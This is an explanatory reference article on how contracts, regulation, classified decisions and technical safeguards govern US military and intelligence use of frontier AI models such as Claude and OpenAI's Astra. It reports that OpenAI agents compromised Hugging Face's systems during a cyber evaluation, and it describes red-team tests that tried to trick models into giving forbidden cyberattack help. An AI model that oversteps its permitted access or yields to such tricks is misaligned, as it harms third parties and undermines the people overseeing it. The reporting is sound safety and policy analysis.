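# Who controls the deployment of powerful AI: contracts, regulation, classified decisions and technical access

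## What does it mean to control the deployment of an AI model?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model: the program processes very large amounts of text and other data while an algorithm adjusts the weights until the output is good enough. The trained model is stored as a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run or alter it. Deployment means making the trained model available for use, whether within the company that made it or by chosen customers, a government or the public. Controlling deployment means deciding who may use the model and for what, and being able to stop uses that break the rules.

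A few companies, most of them American, make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI makes the GPT series, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini and xAI makes Grok. In 2026, control over these models became an open political fight in the United States, most visibly when Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Much of that fight depended on where a model goes after its developer finishes building it and who can still access it there.

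### From the developer to the analyst

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Scientific American reports that the Palantir platform has a security level of up to "secret" and that Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model (a model that reads and writes text) to operate inside classified systems.

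At the start of the chain, Anthropic holds the weights and so controls nearly every choice about deployment. It can withhold a model, choose its customers and train the model to refuse certain requests. When customers use the model through systems Anthropic oversees, it can also monitor for misuse and cut off access. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to end the use of Claude by firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The public version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that encourages some behaviour and discourages other behaviour, separate safeguards that detect and stop harmful activity as it happens, and a usage policy with written rules on what customers may not do.

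A model's weights usually run in a data centre belonging to a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which can suspend customers who break its terms of service. The company tends to see little of what customers do on its machines. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense, but only after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

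Classified work runs on a separate kind of cloud, which defence contractors operate and which is "air-gapped", meaning it has no connection to outside networks. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its main filing in one of its lawsuits against the department, states that after deployment the company has no access to the model, cannot directly see how anyone uses it, and cannot enforce its usage policy or run monitoring software. As a party to the case, Anthropic has an interest in making this claim. But a company official swore to much the same in the California case, adding that Anthropic could not shut the model down, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the department's own witness did not dispute it. Of the three layers, then, only the training goes with the weights. The usage policy becomes a promise that the developer cannot enforce, and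 any monitoring is up to others.

Palantir acts as an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into a system it sells to the government. The integrator decides which databases the model can search and what it can do with the results, and it can also replace the model. After the government turned against Anthropic, one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Because the agency's contract may be with the integrator rather than the developer, the developer's rules can reach the agency indirectly, as terms in that contract.

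The agency is next in the chain. It tests each model before approving it for use, a process that Anthropic calls rigorous and multilayered, and decides which networks and staff get access. It can also keep records of what staff ask and switch the system off. The analyst at the end of the chain makes the most specific choices, deciding what to ask and what to do with the answer, but sees very little of the earlier decisions. If the model refuses a request, the cause may be Anthropic's training, a filter or a setting that the integrator chose, and the screen may not show which.

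The department argued that this still leaves the developer with some control. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that the company could "subtly poison the training data", and two other senior officials pointed to its ability to keep updating the product. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which criticizes the appeals ruling in the department's favor, records that the government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. Two of the three appeals judges nonetheless found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in that case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold, alter or condition access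 to critical technology can be an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

The developer does have power over future versions. An agency that has built its work around Claude will want the next one, and the developer can decline to supply it or can train it differently. But the evidence in these cases suggests that the developer cannot control the copy already running on the classified network.

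### Four means of control

People along this chain, and governments outside it, have four ways of deciding what a model may do.

The first form of control is contractual. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, under a usage policy written for the government. That policy lifted some civilian restrictions but kept others broad enough to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These terms bind only the parties who accept them, but a very large buyer's terms can become close to general rules. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* argues that the Pentagon's conditions for winning contracts can spread well beyond military systems.

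Regulation applies even to people who have not signed a contract. The European Union's AI Act, for example, forbids the sale or use of AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security camera footage. A seller and a buyer cannot waive the ban by contract.

A classified decision is one that officials make in secret, keeping their reasons, and often the decision itself, from the public. In February 2026, newspapers reported that the US military had used Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, then the leader of Venezuela. If the reports are right, someone with authority approved or at least accepted that use, and the public had no chance to object beforehand.

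Technical limits work inside the model or the service that delivers it. They act at the moment of use, without a lawyer or an inspector, but they sometimes fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the Astra model was released, reports tests that tried to trick models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Because roughly one request in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, OpenAI adds other checks, which it warns will sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive security work.

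Different people hold these four means of control, and the four can conflict. In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract in his department include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. An analyst working under such a contract might ask for code to probe a weakness in an enemy network, a request that both the law and the contract allow. A classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks forbidden kinds, may still block it, because the classifier checks only the text it is given, which doesn't include the contract. In a milder case, the standard commercial version of Claude may refuse to handle classified documents even for people authorized to read them, so Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle them better.

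Conversely, a contract can forbid a use that no technical limit prevents, as was the case with Anthropic's usage policy on the classified network. Regulation also has gaps, since the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes the disagreement over principle behind such cases. Anthropic holds that safeguards belong in the model itself. The government regards these as blunt instruments that get in the way of lawful intelligence work, and does not think private firms should dictate them. Both are describing a limit that applies regardless of what the officer using the model is authorized to do.

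### Credible control

In this reference, control is credible when the body exercising it has legal authority, knows what is happening, can act in time, can withstand pressure and is accountable to someone for what it does. Holding one of the four means is not enough to give a body control in any useful sense. This standard is the reference's own, and no statute or court has adopted it.

The licensing of medicines illustrates the five parts. In September 1960 the American drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The Food and Drug Administration had the authority to keep the drug off the market, but by law sales could begin unless it objected within sixty days. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed the application, examined the company's data and found it inadequate. She asked for more, and each time she found the application incomplete, the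 sixty days started again. Merrell complained to her and her superiors for more than a year, but she held out. Late in 1961 doctors abroad connected the drug with severe birth defects. The agency answered to the courts and to Congress, which strengthened the drug laws in 1962.

To use her authority effectively, Kelsey needed both the data and superiors who did not give way. Even so, a licence governs a drug's sale much more firmly than its use, since American doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for purposes the agency never reviewed. A developer whose model runs on an air-gapped network is in a weaker position than the agency was, because it has almost no information, even if its contract gives it some authority.

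### Project Maven

The dispute over military use of AI predates the current models. In April 2017 the Department of Defense set up Project Maven to bring AI into military work, starting with software that picked out objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology. When its employees learned of this, thousands signed a letter of protest and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract.

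The protesters were asking whether the people who make a technology have any say in how an army uses it, a question Anthropic's executives would ask eight years later. The protesters had far less leverage than the executives. They could embarrass their employer or quit, but they had no authority over the contract and could not see what the Pentagon did with the software.

The pressure on Google worked for a time, but Maven continued with other suppliers after Google left. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini was available on GenAI.mil, the US defense department's own AI platform. In court filings that became public in June 2026, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said that the Maven Smart System, which included a government version of Grok, had supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran.

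### Why the stakes rose in 2026

A frontier model can do many jobs, whereas Maven's early software did one narrow job. Some of those jobs used to be safe from abuse because few people had the skills to do them. Rostoum's example in her CEPA article is a government linguist fluent in all 22 Arabic dialects. An agency with only one such linguist has to reserve her for its most important targets. If the agency has a model that handles every dialect, listening to one more person takes almost no extra work.

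The change in 2026 was easiest to measure in cyberattacks. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. With suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. OpenAI had deployed the first model that it treated as "High", the level below, only in February. In one test Astra found and used two zero-days. In another it built a complete attack on a hardened browser. Once the browser opened a single file, the attack escaped its protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

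OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and an alarming result is also a form of advertising. But the company said it was reporting the two zero-days to the software's maintainers, who can check them. OpenAI also had reason to be cautious because, in an earlier incident, its agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. No customer was involved, and Astra was not among the models responsible, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to harden its training and testing systems. When it prepared Astra for release, it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give other defenders access later.

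## How does a government contract decide what a model may be used for?

OpenAI could decide on its own who received Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. When a government is the customer, the developer has to negotiate a contract. How far that contract limits the government depends on its wording and on the type of contract, which determines who can change the terms later, who can end the agreement, and what either side can do about a breach.

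### Three routes to a model

Most federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which supplies standard clauses for most matters a buyer and seller might dispute. Many of these clauses favour the buyer. The government can end the contract whenever it wants ("termination for convenience") and can often order changes to the work. A contractor that thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and file a claim under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978. The agency's own contracting officer decides the claim first. A contractor that loses there can go to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, and if it wins, it usually gets money. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes this in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) as enforcement that reacts to a breach rather than preventing one.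 Money is a reasonable remedy for a late payment, but it does much less for a company that objects because analysts used its model to watch Americans.

The Pentagon used a different kind of agreement for its large AI deals. In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists OpenAI's award as an "other transaction agreement" (OT) for a prototype, and Tillipman describes Anthropic's the same way. An OT is a defence contract outside the FAR. It has no standard clauses, and the department's guide to OTs confirms that the Contract Disputes Act does not cover them, though the parties may choose to copy the Act's procedures into their agreement. Rights to change the terms, terminate or take a dispute to an outside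 judge therefore depend on what the two sides negotiated. A developer can end up with better or worse protection than the FAR would give it, depending on its bargaining power and whether it signed in a hurry.

A model can also reach an agency through a commercial agreement between its developer and an integrator such as Palantir. The two companies can change or end that agreement as its terms allow, and either can sue the other for breaking it. The developer generally cannot bring a contract claim against the agency, with which it has no contract. Any limit it wants the agency to respect has to be included in the integrator's contract with the agency, and sometimes it isn't. TechRadar reports, citing OpenAI employees, that in 2023 the Pentagon was able to use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which had different policies, while OpenAI still prohibited military use.

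A government can get the same model through more than one agreement. Anthropic had an other transaction (OT) agreement with the Pentagon while Claude was also reaching classified networks through Palantir. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular use broke a promise must therefore first find out which agreement covered it.

### The January memo

In a strategy memo of January 2026, Hegseth gave his officials 180 days to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this second instruction applies to the product's refusals and filters as well as to the contract. Hegseth justified the instructions by arguing that moving too slowly was a bigger danger to the department than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully do what people intend.

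The department has a serious case for requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. An officer who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will keep working throughout, and a supplier with its own list of forbidden uses could object during the operation. A single rule for all suppliers also spares commanders from checking a different usage policy for each model. The Pentagon also held that private companies should not try to control how the military operates, as Metz reported in the *New York Times* in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*. Unlike Anthropic's board, the politicians who write the law can be voted out. But "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and the department's own lawyers are the first to decide what the law permits.

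With the memo, the administration also sought to remove Anthropic's usage restrictions, which it had accepted six months earlier. It had agreed to them when it awarded the company its contract in July 2025, according to Rosen in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*.

The Defense Department uses its contracts to influence what models say as well as what people may do with them. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* describes October 2026 guidance on enforcing the administration's rules on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A contractor that receives written notice that a model's output may have broken those rules has 15 business days to respond. Compliance is a material term of the contract, so a contractor that does not correct the problem may be in breach. Each part of the department may adapt the wording to its own purchases.

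### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the civilian government, came close to adopting the same policy. It released a draft clause on 6 March 2026, one week after Hegseth announced he was excluding Anthropic. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that GSA used the comment process for updating its Schedule contracts instead of ordinary rulemaking. These contracts are standing agreements from which agencies order goods and services.

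GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that the clause would have overridden conflicting commercial terms, including vendors' safety policies. Tillipman adds that it would have barred a system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

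GSA then published a second draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the new text narrowed the sweeping licence. The draft also required the government to give written notice, and time to fix the problem, before terminating a contract for cause. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but still wanted a clearer scope and more time to comply.

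GSA issued the final clause on 28 September (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026), and it took effect on 19 October. The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from the agency's usual purchasing rules that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation. GSA has promised formal rulemaking but had given no dates as of early October. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA plans to add it to the Schedule contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

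The final clause is mainly about data. It applies when the government buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The government owns that data, and the contractor may not train models on it without permission. Where the clause conflicts with a vendor's terms of service, the clause prevails. A vendor's ban on a particular use therefore seems to remain in force in civilian contracts unless it conflicts with the clause, which is a large change from the March draft.

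The government still gained some power over the model. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. The contractor has seven days to report any material change that significantly weakens the model's safety guardrails. The contractor must also give the government a way to oversee the system, intervene in it and trace its actions.

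Small integrators may find this hard. When the March draft came out, Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI supplier complied with the whole clause, although its only agreement with that supplier was click-through terms it could not negotiate. GSA has since softened the duty to "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors, but The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that contractors can still be responsible for a model they do not control.

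Eight days after the clause took effect, Anthropic announced an agreement with GSA that offers Claude at a 40% discount to agencies in all three branches of the federal government, as well as state and local bodies. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) notes that the deal did not change the Pentagon's designation, which was shutting the company out.

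### Two ways to write a limit

Anthropic wanted its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons to apply even if the law allowed those uses. Tillipman reports that Anthropic also wanted to keep the power to enforce those limits. Words such as "mass" and "fully" are open to dispute, but the dispute would be over what an analyst did with Claude, and a government lawyer could not settle it by showing that the analyst's search was legal.

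OpenAI's agreement lets the Department of War use its system "for all lawful purposes", with limits that mostly refer to existing rules. The company reached the deal for classified networks on 27 February, the day Hegseth moved against Anthropic, and published parts of it the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The ban on letting the system direct autonomous weapons by itself applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the contract does not require human control unless one of those rules does. The agreement also prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which leaves room for monitoring under constraints.

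OpenAI says that the contract would not loosen if the government relaxed those rules, because it refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published language supports this only in part. It specifies the 25 January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but mentions other directives and "Department policy" without dates. The years attached to the statutes are part of their names and don't fix a version. An unpublished part of the contract may contain a general provision that freezes the rules. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets, which left the public to take the rest on trust.

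Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. On 2 March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an amendment. It provides that, "Consistent with applicable laws", including the Fourth Amendment and two statutes, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A clarifying sentence states the department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased personal data.

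The ban's opening words can be read in two ways. They may state only that the ban is consistent with the law, in which case it can still forbid surveillance that a court would allow. Or they may limit the ban to what is already illegal, so that it adds only a contractual remedy. Tillipman leans towards the second, narrower reading because the rest of the agreement also defers to authorities that the Pentagon interprets.

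The sentence about purchased data is OpenAI's best evidence for the wider reading. Contract lawyers try to read every term as having some effect, and there would be little reason to mention purchased data if the clause covered only searches that were already illegal. But the sentence is written as an explanation of "this limitation", which begins with "consistent with applicable laws", so a lawyer for the department could argue that the sentence cannot be wider than the limitation it explains. Both arguments are reasonable, so the clause leaves in place the doubt it was meant to remove.

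The word "intentionally" also narrows the ban. If an analyst uses the model to follow a foreign official's messages, the results may include messages from Americans who wrote to him. Because she intended to watch the official, the department could say that it did not intentionally surveil Americans, even though she can now read their messages. The published text does not define "domestic surveillance" or set rules for handling material collected incidentally. Tillipman warns that, without such terms, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition".

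On 3 March, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) relayed an Axios report that the parties had not yet formally signed the amendment. OpenAI said in September that its signed agreement reflects its limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

OpenAI says it relies on technical controls as well as contract wording. Its models run only in the cloud, it controls the "safety stack" of filters and monitoring around them, and its own security-cleared staff stay involved. It says rivals loosened their models' safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. This criticism is partly fair, since Anthropic could not see or stop what people did with Claude on an air-gapped network. But the published terms of OpenAI's contract do not establish which takes precedence when a filter blocks a use that the "all lawful purposes"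 clause allows. Altman told employees he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests that the safeguards depend on the government's continued tolerance.

### The classified-network agreements

The fullest public record of these deals comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and later amendments. After Anthropic refused the new terms, the Pentagon quickly reached follow-up agreements with the other three companies to put their models on classified networks.

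These documents help answer a question Tillipman had to leave open in March, when OpenAI would not say what kind of contract it had signed. The document dated 27 February is an amended version of OpenAI's existing Pentagon contract, which is probably the one HigherGov lists as an OT. If so, the Contract Disputes Act does not apply, and OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated. The only dispute term OpenAI has made public is that it could terminate the contract if the government broke it.

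The amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military users, including at combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run US operations. It also has a "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out completely. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received about Google and xAI. Its absence is weak evidence that those companies accepted less oversight, because the government had not yet released their classified-network contracts. OpenAI had asked the department to offer its terms to every lab, but the released papers do not show whether Google or xAI got them.

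All four 2025 agreements give the companies more contact with the military than an ordinary software sale would. The department can brief them on operational missions and threats. The companies comment on its AI strategy, join simulated exercises and forecast the risks of their upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the dangers of their own products. Developers also do not learn from the briefings how the military used their models on a given day. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

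Outsiders have difficulty checking what these contracts say, as a dispute over one phrase shows. One version of OpenAI's contract called for models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to the version with that number. OpenAI says the phrase came from an early draft and that it rejected the wording. The Pentagon says none of its active contracts with the company contain the phrase. But the government's lawyer first told The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case, that the version containing the phrase was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement hours later. The 27 February amendment has a section under the same heading, but the government redacted all of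 its text. OpenAI's account may well be right, but the public cannot confirm it without seeing the contract.

### A search through purchased data

Suppose an analyst at a combatant command is looking for foreign agents. She has a database of phone locations that the department bought from a commercial broker. She asks a model to find every phone that visited a certain foreign consulate in Houston last month and to work out where each owner lives from where the phone is at night. Most of the phones belong to Americans applying for visas. The command's lawyer has concluded that the search is legal.

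The lawyer's opinion does not settle the matter under Anthropic's terms, which ban mass domestic surveillance even when it is legal. Anthropic could argue that the search is "mass" because it reveals the homes of hundreds of Americans, and the department could answer that a search around one building is targeted. Unless the contract names someone to decide, each side will follow its own reading, and the analyst will follow the department's. On an air-gapped network, Anthropic would not know about the search, and only a refusal by Claude, a control set by Palantir, or someone at the command might stop it. If a journalist uncovers the search a year later, Anthropic can protest, go to court, or decline to supply the next model.

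OpenAI's amendment fits the facts more closely, since it explicitly mentions commercially acquired data. The department's lawyer would say that the analyst meant to find foreign agents and that the Americans were incidental. OpenAI could reply that tracing each phone to its owner's home is not incidental. The department's reading again prevails at first, and the text supports it better than Anthropic's terms would, because the ban opens with a reference to applicable law. But OpenAI has a chance to act in time, because the request passes through a system where the company says it runs the filters. A filter might flag the step from phones to homes, but it might also miss it, since a list of coordinates does not show who is American, where the data came from, or why the analyst wants it. If the filter blocks the search, the command can complain that it paid for all lawful uses.

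Once a search has run, an AI company has limited ways to enforce its contract, and the people whose phones are in the database are not parties to either contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Metz that OpenAI could cancel the service and sue for damages but could not force the government to keep its promise. Under a standard Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) contract, the developer would normally have to keep supplying the model while its claim was pending. Under an other transaction (OT) agreement, it would follow whatever dispute procedure the parties had written down. Tillipman expects any ruling to come months or years after the use in question. A company might also be unable to withdraw its model. She cites a *Washington Post* report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers"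 to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

Anthropic's wording would give a company the better argument after the search has happened, while OpenAI's system makes the company more likely to learn about the search while it can still be stopped. A contract that combined the two would protect those visa applicants better than either alone.

### Regulation by contract

Tillipman calls this way of governing military AI "regulation by contract", and she considers it inadequate however well lawyers draft the contracts. The parties to a contract can rewrite it in private, without the public vote needed to change a statute. She points out that OpenAI and the Pentagon revised a surveillance rule after a public backlash, without any formal legal review, and that the public learned of the change from a chief executive's posts on X. She also objects to the administration's wider plans for procurement.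 It is removing many of the FAR's standard requirements while leaving questions about surveillance and targeting to individual deals, so each contract has to settle more with fewer standard rules behind it.

Rosen notes that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were negotiated hastily and in private, without oversight from Congress, and that neither company's limits protect foreigners from mass surveillance. Khlaaf, one of the industry's sharpest critics, objects to private companies making decisions in warfare that belong to states, a position close to the Pentagon's.

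Leaving the details to each purchase also creates practical problems. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took a hypothetical AI project and a hypothetical ordinary software project through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main process for buying software. The guidance worked for general cybersecurity and for delivering software in stages, but it was weak or missing on governing training data, deciding when to retrain a model and noticing when its performance declines. Controls on human oversight were scattered across supplementary documents, so each programme office would have to interpret them itself. This was a paper exercise, and a good office might fill the gaps, but the process does not ensure that it will.

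Defenders can answer that contracts are fast, specific and, for a company facing a deadline, the only option available. OpenAI got a term on purchased data within three days of announcing its deal, while Rosen describes updating a Pentagon directive as a lengthy process. The term also covers a specific practice that broader rules may not mention. In February 2026, a company that refused to bargain until Congress acted would have had to accept "all lawful purposes" with no further limits or lose the work.

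That argument defends the companies well, but it is a weaker defence of the government, which can write regulations and propose laws. Speed also has drawbacks. Altman himself called the February deal "definitely rushed", and two parties who can add a protection in three days can remove it as quickly. GSA's clause suggests that even contract terms can be set more slowly and openly. The agency published its drafts, took two rounds of comments and dropped the "any lawful Government purpose" licence during the process. It can still withdraw the clause without asking Congress, but companies and critics could read the drafts while they debated them.

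OpenAI does not claim that its contracts are enough. In principles published in July, it restates its three limits and backs legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. It says the role of companies like itself is "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

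## What does the law already forbid the military and intelligence agencies to do with AI?

A defense secretary cannot change some of the legal limits that remain under an "any lawful use" clause, because they come from the Constitution, treaties or acts of Congress. The laws of war, for example, prohibit deliberate attacks on civilians whether a pilot or a program picks the target. But no act of Congress bans autonomous weapons, and many of the rules specific to military AI are directives and memoranda that the executive branch wrote for itself and can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

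### Human judgment over the use of force

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The department first issued the directive in 2012, and this section describes the January 2023 version.

The directive permits such weapons only if their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service to explain this phrase. On her reading, people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it by hand.

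Suppose a commander wants to stop an armoured column at night. She studies the area, finds no civilian traffic, and launches twenty drones to destroy any tanks they find there in the next hour. Nobody approves the strike on each tank. Her decision could satisfy the directive, in which case an "any lawful use" clause would allow it. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would probably still rule it out.

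Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military uses them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an "urgent military need". Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles while an operator supervises.

The standard is hard to define. According to Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the Pentagon's critics and supporters do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports an argument that designers can build the necessary checks into the weapon. If so, engineers might exercise much of the human judgment months before a battle. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told the journal that developers' decisions matter more as a system becomes more autonomous.

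The review process also leaves out much of what frontier models do in war. A model that reads intelligence reports and recommends targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon if the officer chooses the target. Rostoum warns in an article for CEPA that such a model still shapes the options the officer sees and shortens the time for checking them. Strikes supported by the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran averaged about one target every three minutes. Many teams can work at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each target. The advocacy group ARI wants a stricter rule requiring an operator to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

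### Rules the executive can rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which says that earlier administrations slowed the military's adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy".

Congress has no vote on the new text of the directive, but the defence act for fiscal 2024 entitles it to a briefing within 30 days of any change. Later acts also require annual reports on autonomous weapons until the end of 2029 and written notice of each waiver within 30 days (section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act). The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver and its expected length, though the department may add a classified annex. Because OpenAI's contract names the January 2023 version of the directive,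 a rewrite could leave the contract stricter than the department's own policy.

Trump's memorandum removed other limits immediately by rescinding a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had listed uses of AI that national security agencies had to avoid, including tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights and taking humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new memorandum instead prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that this "pays lip service" to those protections. The criticism has some force, since a ban on unlawful surveillance adds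 little to existing law.

The Department of Homeland Security has loosened its rules in a similar way. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department quietly revised its AI directive to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including bans on particular uses. The officer must document the reasons and cannot waive laws or government-wide policy. The department kept its ban on relying solely on AI output for an arrest or search, but that ban is in the same directive, so the officer may be able to waive it too.

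### What the government may collect about Americans

Limits on surveillance have a firmer legal basis. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", and the government usually needs a judge's warrant to search a home or listen to a phone call. But for decades courts held that people lose most of this protection for information they share with a business, such as a bank.

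The Supreme Court limited that principle in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records from his phone companies without a warrant. The Court ruled they needed one, partly because such records reveal so much about a person's life. But it called the decision narrow and declined to consider collection for national security. The case also concerned records the government had demanded, whereas agencies can often buy similar data.

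The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The order must be based on evidence that the target works for a foreign power. Section 702 of the act, which came up for renewal in 2026, has a looser standard for foreigners abroad. It lets the government compel American communications companies to help collect those foreigners' messages without a separate court order for each target.

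Under section 702, the government also collects the messages that Americans send to its foreign targets. The rules have allowed agencies to search these messages for an American's name or email address, often without a warrant, so Rostoum's claim that the government does not analyse them is too reassuring. A model could make such searches more revealing by summarising years of messages in several languages.

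The largest gap in these legal limits is data that agencies buy. A 1986 law limits when phone companies and online services can give customer records to the government, but it does not cover most data brokers, the firms that collect and resell personal information. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data, including data from the United States, and did not believe *Carpenter* required a warrant for it. The Pentagon's manual for its intelligence units treats information that the public can buy as publicly available.

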